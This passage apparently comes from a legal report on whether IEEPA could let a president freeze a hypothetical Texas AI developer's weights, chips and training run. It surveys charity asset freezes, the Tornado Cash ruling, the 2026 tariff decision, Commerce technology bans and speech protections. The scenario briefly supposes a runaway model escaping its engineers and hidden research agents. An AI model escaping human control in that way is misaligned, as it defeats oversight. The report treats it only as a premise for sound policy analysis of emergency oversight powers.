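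The Holy Land Foundation, a charity near Dallas, argued more narrowly that IEEPA reaches property only if a foreigner has a legally enforceable interest in it. The D.C. Circuit (2003) recounted that the trial judge rejected this argument based on the statute's text. The appeals judges unanimously upheld the freeze on the charity's assets and found "ample evidence" for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Upholds Freezing of Islamic Charity's Assets*. The Department of Justice's brief opposing Supreme Court review, *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, cited Treasury's own definitions of "property" and "interest". *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc* concerned an Oregon affiliate of a worldwide organization headquartered in Saudi Arabia.

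Judges also deferred heavily to Treasury on the evidence. In a case about another charity, the D.C. Circuit (2007) called its standard of review "highly deferential".

The courts did impose some requirements, most of them in a case from Ohio. In February 2006, Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, while it investigated whether the group supported Hamas. The freeze covered about $1 million in bank accounts and effectively closed the charity. Treasury took more than a year to acknowledge a letter challenging it. In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), Chief Judge Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by seizing the assets without probable cause or a warrant. He also ruled that it had failed to give KindHearts proper notice and a chance to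 respond.

The government had argued that the earlier charity cases settled whether a freeze counts as a seizure. According to the Charity & Security Network, Carr thought those cases addressed a different question, whether a freeze takes property in a way that requires compensation. A seizure requires only interference with possession, even if it is temporary.

An order freezing Brazos's chips and weights would interfere with possession too. The KindHearts ruling does not bind judges in Texas, but a careful government would still ask a judge for a warrant that night, which would take little time. The government probably would not have to hold a hearing before the freeze. Easterbrook allowed it to postpone the hearing in an emergency because a warning would give an enemy time to move the assets. He noted that the owner could seek compensation later if the freeze was invalid. A warning would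 likewise give Brazos time to copy its weights, which it could do even faster than a charity could move its money.

The charity cases are weaker support for the claim that Brazos has foreign property. Treasury acted against the charities because of where their money went and who was behind them, whereas Brazos trains models for itself. Easterbrook's reasoning would apply well if Brazos were training a model for a foreign government to control, but it applies much less well to a company with some foreign investors and customers. His colleague Judge Cudahy cautioned that the idea of a foreign interest could be "tenuous" in some cases and needed careful handling.

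### Software that no one owns

The meaning of "property" came up in a case about Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't trace who sent what to whom. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. The sanctions covered a set of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a public network. The developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove at least 20 of them.

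Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), holding that property must be capable of being owned. The court found that no one could own these programs because no one could alter them, delete them or keep anyone else from using them. Even the hackers could go on using them despite the sanctions. Willett suggested that Congress might want to update the law for such technology but said judges could not.

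Federal trial judges in Texas have to follow this decision. It helps the government on one point, because Brazos's weights easily pass the test. Brazos keeps them on its own servers, where it can change them, delete them or lock people out. *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a note by the law firm BCLP, makes a similar point about networks whose operators keep some control. The ruling would be more of an obstacle if the weights had leaked or Brazos had published them, because no one can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied. Even then, Brazos might still own a legal right in the weights, such as a copyright, and Willett accepted that copyrights are property.

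The decision is less helpful to the government on how much judges should defer to Treasury. IEEPA lets the president issue regulations "prescribing definitions", so officials could quickly define a foreign shareholder as having an interest in everything the company owns. But Willett faulted the trial judge for giving Treasury's definition of "property" heightened deference. He wrote that, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges must find the best reading of a law, not merely a permissible one. He left open how much weight an official definition deserves when Congress has authorized the president to write it. He also did not decide what counts as an "interest", which is the question that matters most to Brazos, so a judge in Texas would have little binding guidance on it.

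### Brazos's foreign links, one by one

Treasury's North Korea regulations already define property broadly, to include stocks, liens, leaseholds, copyrights, and contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The government could probably show that foreigners have many interests at Brazos. It would be harder to show that any of them is an interest in the weights or the training run.

Brazos's foreign investors own shares in the company, and the company owns the weights and the cluster. Leading developers also have foreign investors. Japan's SoftBank is one of the largest in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. The president could freeze a hostile investor's shares and block the dividends, but a shareholder with 5 percent can't use the weights or the cluster. Easterbrook considered who could control the assets and benefit from them, not just who formally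 owned them, and a small passive investor has almost no control. The analysis would be different for an investor who controlled the company or had a contract for a copy of the successor's weights.

The government could reply that every shareholder benefits from the company's property, and that Congress wrote "any interest". But foreigners own shares in most large American companies, so on this reading IEEPA would cover nearly all of those companies' factories, patents and laboratories whenever the president found a foreign threat. Willett rejected a similar argument about the words "any property", reasoning that "any" does not change the meaning of the word after it.

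A foreign lender could matter more than a foreign shareholder. If Brazos had borrowed from an overseas bank and pledged the cluster as security, the bank would have a lien on the chips themselves.

The government's case is strongest for leased chips, because a foreign company that leases chips to Brazos still owns them. An order prohibiting their use would match the words of section 1702 exactly. If Brazos tried to end the foreign interest by buying the chips, the president could block the purchase, since it would itself be a dealing in foreign property. The case is weaker for imported chips that Brazos has already bought and paid for. Their foreign maker once owned them, but section 1702 covers property in which a foreigner "has" an interest. In the part about records and reports, Congress wrote "has or has had", which suggests that it knew how to include past interests when it wanted to.

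Even if Brazos leased chips from a foreign owner, the order would reach only those chips, because leasing them out does not give the owner an interest in the weights. If a tenth of the cluster were foreign-owned, Brazos could probably reload its last checkpoint on the rest and continue more slowly. If the whole cluster were foreign-owned, the order would stop the run until Brazos found other chips.

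Foreign customers have contracts, and a contract is property, so the president could stop Brazos from serving those customers unless the exception for information (which protects some cross-border flows) applied. But a customer buys answers, not a share of the model. In the Tornado Cash case, Willett compared this kind of right to a homeowner's contract for trash removal, which gives the homeowner a right to the service but not ownership of the person who provides it.

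Licensed data is a closer question. Suppose Brazos trains on text licensed from a foreign publisher, which keeps the copyright. The publisher has an interest in the text, so the president could prohibit Brazos from using it, but Brazos could then remove the text and continue training. The government would prefer to argue that the publisher also has an interest in the partly trained weights, because the text has already shaped them. Whether it does would depend on the license. If the license gave the publisher royalties from the finished model or some control over it, the argument would be reasonable. If Brazos had paid a flat fee for permission to train, the publisher would have nothing more to collect and no say over the weights.

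Officials could also combine these links and argue that the whole run involves foreign property, since Section 1702 covers "transactions involving" such property. But a company that runs its own weights on its own chips isn't transacting with anyone, and a foreign interest in one input does not obviously extend to the rest.

The president would therefore do better to base the order on specific foreign-owned equipment than on Brazos's shareholders. Whether that order would stop the work depends on how much of the equipment foreigners own, which officials would need to find out before the emergency.

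### What the tariff case decided

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the tariff case the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026, the government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in one sentence of IEEPA. The government would have to rely on the same sentence to halt domestic AI development.

IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a six-justice majority, did not think the word "regulate" authorized them. Congress often lets agencies "regulate" something, but the government could not name another law in which that word included a power to tax. The government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the law covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

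Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, in reasoning that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Under that doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they find that a law grants a power with vast consequences. The Court had used it to block President Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers. Roberts noted that no president had imposed tariffs under IEEPA in almost 50 years, and that the government itself described the stakes in trillions of dollars.

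The government's lawyers argued that IEEPA should be exempt because Congress writes emergency laws broadly so that presidents can respond to the unexpected. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and pointing out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force. These three justices therefore treat an emergency as a reason to look for clear wording in the law.

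Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the law led to the same result. She counted nine verbs and 11 acts in the sentence, which combine to make 99 things a president can do. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so a power to tax imports would be "the odd man out". Jackson also relied on the congressional reports behind the law, including the Senate's, which described a power to control or freeze property transactions "where a foreign interest is involved".

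Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought tariffs had long been a normal way to regulate imports, as President Nixon's 1971 surcharge showed. He also argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may give the president its power over foreign trade without violating the separation of powers.

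### Why a ban is different from a tax

The tariff ruling does not rule out a halt. Roberts reasoned that a president who can forbid all imports from a country still can't take the milder step of taxing them, because taxing is a different kind of power, one that raises money for the Treasury and that the Constitution gives to Congress. A halt would raise no money. It would prohibit the use of property, and both "prohibit" and "use" are in IEEPA's text, so it is one of the 99 actions Kagan described.

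Roberts also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The government could fairly argue that the Court decided only the tariff question, and that a halt relies on IEEPA's plainest words.

Those words still apply only to foreign property, and the ruling makes the government's task harder. In a passage that all six justices in the majority joined, Roberts wrote that each verb allows an action against foreign actors or "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Brazos sells its services abroad, so it loosely fits the second group, but neither the training run nor the research agents are foreign commerce. Kagan similarly described the powers as restrictions or controls on foreign commerce. The justices were explaining why the powers don't include tariffs, not ruling on domestic research, so a judge could decline to extend these descriptions. But most judges would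 probably take them seriously, since six justices joined Roberts's.

### A first use against domestic research

A halt would apparently be the first use of IEEPA to stop an American company's research on its own premises. The lack of precedent would hurt the government's case with the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine, because they treated the absence of earlier tariffs under IEEPA as a sign that Congress had never granted the power to impose them. Kagan also gave weight to past practice, but found the doctrine unnecessary.

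The government's best response would be that it had stopped one company, not remade an industry. Treasury regularly freezes the property of single companies and individuals, and no one calls that a major question. Brazos would answer that judges should consider the power the president is claiming as well as the order itself. If foreign shareholders are enough to justify this halt, the president could halt almost any large company in the country. Roberts objected to similar breadth in a reading that allowed tariffs on any product from any country for any length of time.

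This is another reason to base the order on leased chips. An order that stops Americans from using foreign-owned equipment resembles what presidents have done under IEEPA for decades. It would also give Barrett more evidence that IEEPA authorizes it. She sees the major questions doctrine as a way of finding the most natural reading of a law, and she accepts clues short of an explicit statement. By her account, Gorsuch wants Congress to speak precisely whenever it delegates a major power.

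The dissenters might not support a halt either. Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs also covers national security, and he might well apply it if the president had evidence of foreign spies. But one of his reasons for treating the tariffs as foreign affairs was that they did not apply to goods made in America, whereas a halt would apply to models trained here. Thomas may be even harder to persuade. He thinks Congress can delegate its power over foreign trade but not the power to make rules that deprive people of property at home, however clearly it does so. If he saw the halt as a rule about domestic business, that reasoning would favor striking it down.

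## Do the IEEPA rules on technology transactions offer a route to a halt?

These rules could cut Brazos off from some foreign customers, suppliers and investors, but they probably could not stop its training run or its research agents. Every rule depends on dealings with a foreign party, usually one with ties to a hostile government. Presidents have used IEEPA to create these standing rules for technology companies since 2019. The appeal of extending one to Brazos, instead of writing a new order, is that the government would already have a declared emergency, experienced staff and procedures for demanding information.

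### Four standing rules

The broadest rule covers the supply chain for information and communications technology. In Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over technology that reaches Americans from companies under the influence of foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department's rule under that order binds everyone involved in a transaction, including an American buyer. The rule, listed in AGORA as *ICTS Transaction Review Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), applies to products and services from anyone a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Commerce keeps the list of adversaries, which includes China and Russia. If a transaction is too risky, the department can ban it or allow it on conditions. The rule covers AI and advanced computing, among other technologies. Commerce published a new ban under it on December 1, 2026, so it was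 still in force then.

The second set of rules concerns cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 told Commerce to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Both orders rely on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that, as Bullock and colleagues describe it, would require providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could produce an advanced model useful for malicious hacking. Providers would also have to make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers.

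The cloud proposal now has a weaker legal basis, because Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and left only the 2021 order to support it. Commerce has since used export controls to address a related problem. On November 16, 2026, it issued a rule covering remote access to computing power at certain foreign data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

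The third rule binds American investors. In Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, Biden declared an emergency over sensitive technologies, including AI, in "countries of concern". The Treasury Department's rule, which took effect in January 2025, bans some American investments in certain Chinese technology companies and requires investors to report others.

The fourth binds American companies that hold large amounts of sensitive personal data. Under Executive Order 14117 of February 2024, the Justice Department bans or restricts deals that would give a country of concern access to that data. These include sales by data brokers, as well as jobs and investments that come with access. The department's rule took effect in April 2025.

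None of the four restricts what an American company does with its own technology when no foreigner is involved.

### From referral to final determination

The supply-chain rule comes closest to a shutdown power. A case begins when another agency refers a transaction to Commerce or Commerce finds one itself. Officials then ask whether the rule covers that kind of transaction, whether a person with ties to a foreign adversary designed, developed, made or supplied the technology, and whether it poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk. They can demand documents and testimony under oath. A company that learns of the review must immediately preserve its records.

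If the answer to all three questions is yes, Commerce sends its assessment to other agencies, which have 21 days to comment. It then writes an initial determination, gives the agencies another 21 days' notice, and serves it on the company. The company has 30 days to object or propose ways to reduce the risk. Commerce must consider the reply and ask the other agencies to agree, and they have 14 days to respond. The final determination is due within 180 days of the initial one, although the secretary of commerce can extend that deadline.

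These waits add up to as many as 86 days, not counting the investigation. Brazos might finish training its successor in that time. However, if following every step would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security, the secretary can depart from the procedures as far as necessary to prevent it. Commerce could use this exception to serve an order on the same night. The exception applies only to procedure, so the case would still have to involve a foreign adversary.

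Skipping the steps would also give the company an argument in court. Ellison (2021), in *Trust the Process*, argues that the government owes technology companies notice, with at least the unclassified reasons, and a chance to reply before an IEEPA ban takes away their business. The ordinary procedure provides all of this, including an unclassified explanation in the initial determination. The charity cases suggest that judges might accept a delayed hearing in a real emergency, but Brazos would have a stronger argument than a company that had received the usual 30 days.

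### Three bans and how long they took

Commerce first used the rule to ban a company's products when it acted against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software with an American subsidiary. This was the first final determination under the 2019 order (Covington, *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule*, 2024). The Justice Department asked for a review on August 25, 2021 (determination in the Federal Register, 2024), and Commerce announced the ban almost three years later, on June 20, 2024. Kaspersky had replied to the initial determination and offered ways to reduce the risk, but Commerce imposed the ban anyway.

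Even then, the software did not stop working at once. Kaspersky could keep sending antivirus updates to its American customers until September 29, 2024, 101 days after the announcement, presumably to give them time to switch. From that date, the ban also covered resale and the use of Kaspersky's software inside other products, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Kaspersky announced that it would start closing its American operations on July 20, before the deadline, because the business was no longer viable, International Trade Insights (2024) reported.

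Commerce used an order under IEEPA to end the business of Kaspersky's US subsidiary. That precedent is encouraging for a president who wants to close Brazos, but Commerce acted because the subsidiary's parent company was Russian and subject to Russian law. The rule would not have applied if an American company without Russian ties had owned and run the same product.

In January 2025, Commerce used the same powers against a whole class of products. Its rule on connected vehicles bars cars containing certain communications or self-driving technology that comes from companies with ties to China or Russia. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The rule also prevents carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them in an American factory. It therefore reaches domestic manufacturing,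 but again only because of who controls the manufacturer. Commerce took about ten months to go from its first request for comments to the final rule, which is quick for regulating an industry but too slow for a danger that is days away.

The newest ban is the closest to Brazos's business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Final Determination* (2026), issued by the Commerce bureau that runs the program, orders RETN US, a network operator, to stop providing internet connections, cloud computing and links between data centers to Americans. The company must remove its equipment from American networks by January 1, 2027, one month after the notice was due to appear, and send the bureau proof by 10 a.m. that day. Commerce's staff evidently know how to order a company to turn off computing services and check that it has complied. But if Brazos's data center used RETN for its connection,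 Brazos would only have to find another carrier to keep its chips running.

### How export controls survived without a statute

Presidents have stretched IEEPA before, and Congress has tolerated it. The Export Administration Act, which governed exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, was a temporary law that Congress had to keep renewing. When it expired in 1983, President Reagan declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered the export controls to continue. Congress's failure to renew the act was part of the emergency he declared. According to Casey and colleagues, he described foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology, now that the act had expired, as an unusual and extraordinary threat.

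Later presidents did the same whenever the act lapsed. President George W. Bush declared the last of these emergencies in August 2001, and he and his successors renewed it every year. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. So for 17 years, one of the government's main systems for controlling technology depended on an emergency declaration. According to a chart by Casey and Wilhelm (2022), IEEPA still supported some controls related to weapons of mass destruction in 2022.

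Courts generally accepted the arrangement. In 1987 the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for attempting to violate the export rules, even though the act had expired and had never expressly made attempts a crime. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit allowed Commerce to keep export records confidential during a lapse, partly because Congress had known about the practice and seemed to approve of it.

Courts did set some limits on the president's use of IEEPA. A trial judge in Washington held in 2005 that the president could not use it to revive the export rules on conspiracy, because neither IEEPA nor the export statute covered conspiracy when Congress passed IEEPA. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that an order under IEEPA could not give the court power to hear a company's appeal. According to Casey and colleagues, the cases usually depended on whether IEEPA itself authorized the president's action.

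The precedent shows that Congress may tolerate a doubtful emergency for a long time if it likes the result. Congress created the export controls, renewed them repeatedly and eventually made them permanent. But a president who halted Brazos could not claim to be continuing a program that Congress had approved.

The export controls also stretched a different part of IEEPA, the requirement of an emergency. Calling an expired law an emergency was odd, but exports always involve a foreign destination, so the foreign connection was easy to find. The danger at Brazos might be a much more convincing emergency, but the government lacks a foreign connection there, and 17 years of export orders do not help it show one.

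### The stepping-stone argument

Some supporters of AI regulation have suggested building on the existing rules. The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a 2024 set of proposals, recommended that officials decide in advance which AI dangers would justify emergency powers and which orders they could expand. One idea was to use the emergency over foreign investment to freeze assets connected to AI and to countries of concern. A bolder one was to regulate dealings related to a runaway model, even an American one, on the grounds that it was trained on foreign-made chips. But foreign chips are a weak basis for claiming either a foreign threat or a foreign interest in the model.

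Bullock and colleagues made a more modest proposal, that the government require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Such a sale involves a foreign customer, so the foreign interest is real. At Brazos, this condition could bring in inspectors, who might learn about the research agents that nobody outside the company can see. A company with large foreign revenues would probably agree to the evaluation, but Brazos could instead give up its foreign customers for a few months and keep training.

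Commerce might try to set a harsher condition, under which Brazos could serve foreigners only if it stopped the training run. This would use a power over foreign sales to put pressure on domestic work. It would probably be unlawful under the U.S. Court of International Trade's reading of IEEPA, which requires a direct link between the measure and the threat. A condition requiring tests of the product Brazos was actually selling would be easier to defend.

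The emergency declarations behind the existing rules would save almost no time, because a president can write a new one in an evening. They might not be usable anyway, since IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat. The existing emergencies concern suppliers under adversaries' influence, foreign hackers, investment in rival countries and foreign access to Americans' data. An American model that escapes from American engineers is a different threat. The existing rules' penalties would save no time either, because any order under IEEPA carries the same ones.

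The staff and the information powers are more useful. Officials who have handled bans like RETN's could draft an order for Brazos faster and with fewer mistakes than a new team. They could also send Brazos a demand for records about its foreign dealings the same night. The company would have to preserve those records, which might include logs of the training run. It is less certain that the staff will still be there. The lawyer Jeydel, in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, thinks that a wave of new rules from the Federal Communications Commission has put the future of Commerce's supply-chain office in question.

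A defender of the stepping-stone approach could reply that IEEPA's foreign limit is already close to meaningless. Casey and colleagues observe that few large transactions today lack some foreign interest, and they quote a scholar who called the protection for purely domestic dealings "a limitation without substance". On this view, an order against Brazos would be one more small extension of a power that presidents have been expanding for decades.

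That fairly describes how presidents have used the law, but it is a risky basis for a domestic halt. The bans on Kaspersky and RETN applied to companies that sold to Americans and that Commerce judged to be under an adversary's influence. The proposed cloud rule concerns foreign customers. An order halting a US company's work on its own chips would lack the foreign involvement that made those earlier steps defensible, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling suggests that judges are now paying closer attention to what IEEPA's words cover.

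### The researcher on a work visa

The supply-chain rule does have one definition that could cause Brazos trouble. It counts any citizen of a foreign adversary as "subject to the jurisdiction" of that country, wherever they live, unless they are also an American citizen or permanent resident. A Chinese researcher working at Brazos on a temporary visa fits this definition. The rule also treats technology as coming from such a person if they operate, maintain or update it.

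A government lawyer could use this to argue that a person under an adversary's jurisdiction developed the model, since the researcher helped to develop it. AI is on the list of covered technologies, and "use" is one of the transactions that Commerce can ban. Brazos's foreign customers could meet the rule's requirement of some foreign interest in the property, because the rule accepts indirect interests, including an interest in a contract for the service. Commerce could then find that using the model poses an unacceptable risk to national security and order Brazos to stop.

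Read literally, the rule might permit this. Dismissing the researcher would not solve Brazos's problem, because the rule covers technology that such a person has already developed. The argument would still probably fail in court. Commerce's rule cannot give the department more power than IEEPA does, and neither an employee's nationality nor a customer's contract gives a foreigner an interest in the weights. The adversary also has no control over the technology, which is a factor Commerce is supposed to consider.

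The declared threat is another obstacle, because the 2019 emergency concerns the risk that adversaries will exploit technology that their own people or companies supply. An order against Brazos would fit that emergency reasonably well if the researcher were sabotaging the run for the Chinese government, but not if officials feared an accidental engineering failure.

### What Commerce could order at Brazos

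Commerce could make a good case for cutting off Brazos's customers in China or Russia. It would probably need a new order, because the supply-chain rule mainly covers what Americans acquire and use, not what they sell. It would also have to overcome IEEPA's exception for information, which TikTok used to win a preliminary injunction in 2020. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic also targeted foreign users, but under export-control law.

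If Brazos used Chinese or Russian software to run its cluster, Commerce could ban that software, which might interrupt the training run until Brazos installed a replacement. The Treasury rule would cover an investment by Brazos in a Chinese AI company, and the data rule could prevent a Chinese investor from seeing Americans' health records Brazos had collected for training. Each of these orders would address a real foreign risk, but Brazos could comply with all of them by ending the foreign connection, and then continue work on the successor.

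The training run, the research agents and the weights on Brazos's own storage don't require the day-to-day involvement of any foreign customer, supplier or investor. An order against any of them would have to rely on the broader arguments about foreign shareholders or foreign-owned chips, and the technology rules add little to those arguments.

The cloud proposal shows how poorly the standing rules fit this danger. If Brazos leased spare chips to a foreign developer, it would have to identify that customer and might have to report the customer's training run to Commerce. But an American cloud provider that rented chips to Brazos for its own dangerous run would have nothing to report, because Brazos is a Texas company.

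## Are model weights and AI outputs exempt as information or protected as speech?

Brazos could make a good case that the law protects its public service, because customers use it to get information. Its case would be much weaker for its training run and research agents, which send nothing to anyone outside the company.

The company would have two separate defenses. The first is IEEPA's exception for information that crosses the border, which limits only what a president does under IEEPA and which Congress could repeal. The second is the First Amendment, which limits orders under any statute, including one that Congress might write for AI. Judges usually consider the statutory defense first because they prefer to avoid deciding constitutional questions.

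### The exception for information

Under section 1702(b) of title 50, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption applies to any format, whether or not the exchange is commercial. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds, but not software.

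Congress added the exception in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from countries under embargo. Lawyers often call it the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman. The Treasury Department then interpreted the exception to cover physical objects but not broadcasts, and in 1990 a federal judge let the department block ABC's deal to televise the Pan American Games from Havana. In 1994 Congress responded by adding the word "information" and making clear that the exception applied regardless of the medium of transmission.

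Treasury's sanctions regulations still limit the exemption to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. An American distributor can import a finished Iranian film, for example, but can't commission a new one. The statute has no such condition, but the Third Circuit accepted Treasury's rule in 2011 when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had marketed adaptable planning software to Iranian companies. The judges deferred to Treasury's reading of the statute, however, and courts have had less room to defer to agencies since 2024.

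Congress also excluded some exports from the exception, including certain ones that the government already controls for national security reasons and anything that the espionage laws forbid.

### The TikTok and WeChat orders

The exception had its biggest test in 2020. That August, President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video app TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department then published a list of banned transactions for each, with five for TikTok. The first, which Law & Crime reproduced, would have stopped app stores from distributing the app or its updates from the night of September 27. The other four were due to take effect on November 12 and would have cut off services the app needed to function, such as internet hosting and content delivery, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

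TikTok sued in Washington, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the first ban hours before it was due to begin. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Nichols (2020) found that the exception probably applied because the app carried films, photographs and news across borders. The government argued that Commerce was regulating business services, not the videos, and that the espionage laws took TikTok's data outside the exception. Nichols found the espionage argument implausible for the kind of thing people post on TikTok. He did not need to rule on the company's First Amendment claim.

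Three TikTok creators brought a separate case in Philadelphia, *Marland v. Trump*. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them emergency relief in September but blocked the November bans on October 30. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021) reports that she found the videos "expressive and informative". The government again argued that it was restricting only "business-to-business transactions". According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2021), she thought this argument ignored the word "indirectly", because Americans could not have exchanged videos on the app without the services the bans covered.

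Nichols blocked the remaining four bans in December. He relied again on IEEPA, and also on administrative law because Commerce had failed to consider milder measures, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*.

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco relied on the Constitution, finding that the users had raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, so she compared the ban to closing a channel of communication before anyone could speak. The government argued that it was responding to a security threat, regardless of what users said. She accepted that the threat was serious but saw little evidence that banning the app for everyone was necessary, and mentioned keeping it off government devices as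 an alternative.

These rulings were preliminary. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided whether the judges were right.

Congress later passed its own TikTok ban, which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The April 2024 law required app stores and hosting companies to stop serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. IEEPA's exception had no bearing on the case because Congress had not relied on IEEPA. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, but upheld it because it served the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, an interest that did not depend on what those users said.

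The 2024 law restricted much the same services as the 2020 orders. Congress had built a better record and given the owner a way to avoid the restrictions, but it also had a power that the president lacked under IEEPA.

### Published weights and secret weights

If Brazos had posted a model's weights online for anyone to download, the exception would probably cover them. The file crosses borders, it is already finished, and people download it much as they would a book or a film. Treasury's regulations exclude software from the exception only if it is subject to Commerce's export controls. Bullock and colleagues explain that published software generally isn't.

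The government's best reply would be that weights are a working tool that nobody reads, so they aren't "information" in the sense Congress meant. The argument is reasonable, but Congress didn't limit the word to material that people read. A judge in doubt would probably also count it against the government that the order was meant to stop a publication.

Brazos keeps its weights secret. Bullock and colleagues consider it legally uncertain whether sending weights overseas falls within the exception. The weights file exists, so it meets Treasury's requirement that the material be finished, and so does a checkpoint from the half-trained successor. But unpublished software is normally subject to export controls, so Treasury could use its software exclusion to deny the exception. Congress's exclusion for controlled exports would help the government less, because in May 2025 the Trump administration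 withdrew the rule that would have put model weights on Commerce's control list.

This uncertainty matters only for the part of a halt that prevents Brazos from transferring the weights abroad. An order that freezes the weights on a server in Texas does not regulate an import or an export. Moving them to another American data center would not be an export either.

### A model's answers

When a customer in Toronto asks Brazos's model a question, the answer leaves the country as text, which is information in the ordinary sense of the word. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its product on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, sued the government on June 23, 2026 over the export-control letter that had led Anthropic to withdraw the model, claiming, among other things, that Fable and its outputs were informational materials. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's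 *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

The obvious problem with the claim was that Commerce had relied on the export-control statute, which has no such exception. War on the Rocks quotes Legion's lawyers as arguing that the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", including IEEPA.

No judge seems to have ruled on the argument. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, as the law firm Steptoe reported. Legion then dropped the suit. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process.

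In an IEEPA case, the government would argue that the model writes each answer to order, so the answer doesn't exist when the customer subscribes or even when the customer asks. On Treasury's reading, Brazos is selling a custom writing service. The TikTok rulings weaken this argument, because most of the videos that the bans would have blocked didn't exist yet either. But the two cases differ, because TikTok passed on videos that its users made, whereas Brazos's own system produces the answers.

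Some answers would probably lose protection in any case. A model can likely produce technical information that export rules already restrict, and Just Security gives the example of code for a missile guidance system. That would justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak reason to block others, such as recipes or tax advice.

### The act of training

Training is the hardest activity to fit within the exception. Chips in Texas adjust numbers stored in Texas, and nothing has to cross a border. Brazos would have to rely on the word "indirectly" and argue that stopping the training run prevents the export of answers the successor would later give.

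Beetlestone's reasoning doesn't extend that far. The TikTok bans would have ended an existing exchange of videos among millions of people, and this was plainly their purpose. The successor has no users yet. If the exception protected anything that might later produce information, the president could not use IEEPA to freeze a hostile state's printing equipment or a foreign-owned chip factory.

The exception does give the government an awkward choice, because IEEPA applies only if there is a foreign interest in Brazos's property. The government could rely on Brazos's foreign customers, but their interest depends on the cross-border flow of answers, which the exception may protect. The exception is almost irrelevant if the government instead relies on chips that Brazos leases from a foreign owner.

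### When code is speech

Unlike the exception, the First Amendment also applies to purely domestic activity, so Brazos could raise it against any part of a halt. Its lawyers would begin with three cases from around 2000 about computer code.

In *Bernstein*, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without the license that export rules required. The Ninth Circuit sided with him in 1999. It found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision isn't binding.

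The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger* (2000), another challenge to the encryption rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers communicate in it much as musicians communicate in written scores. Under this ruling, judges weigh the code's practical effects later, when they decide whether a regulation is justified.

*Corley* (2001) concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit reasoned that code one programmer shares with another can be speech, even if it is object code, the version that a computer runs, but that instructions to a computer are never speech. The court upheld the ban on distributing the program because Congress had targeted its ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to other programmers.

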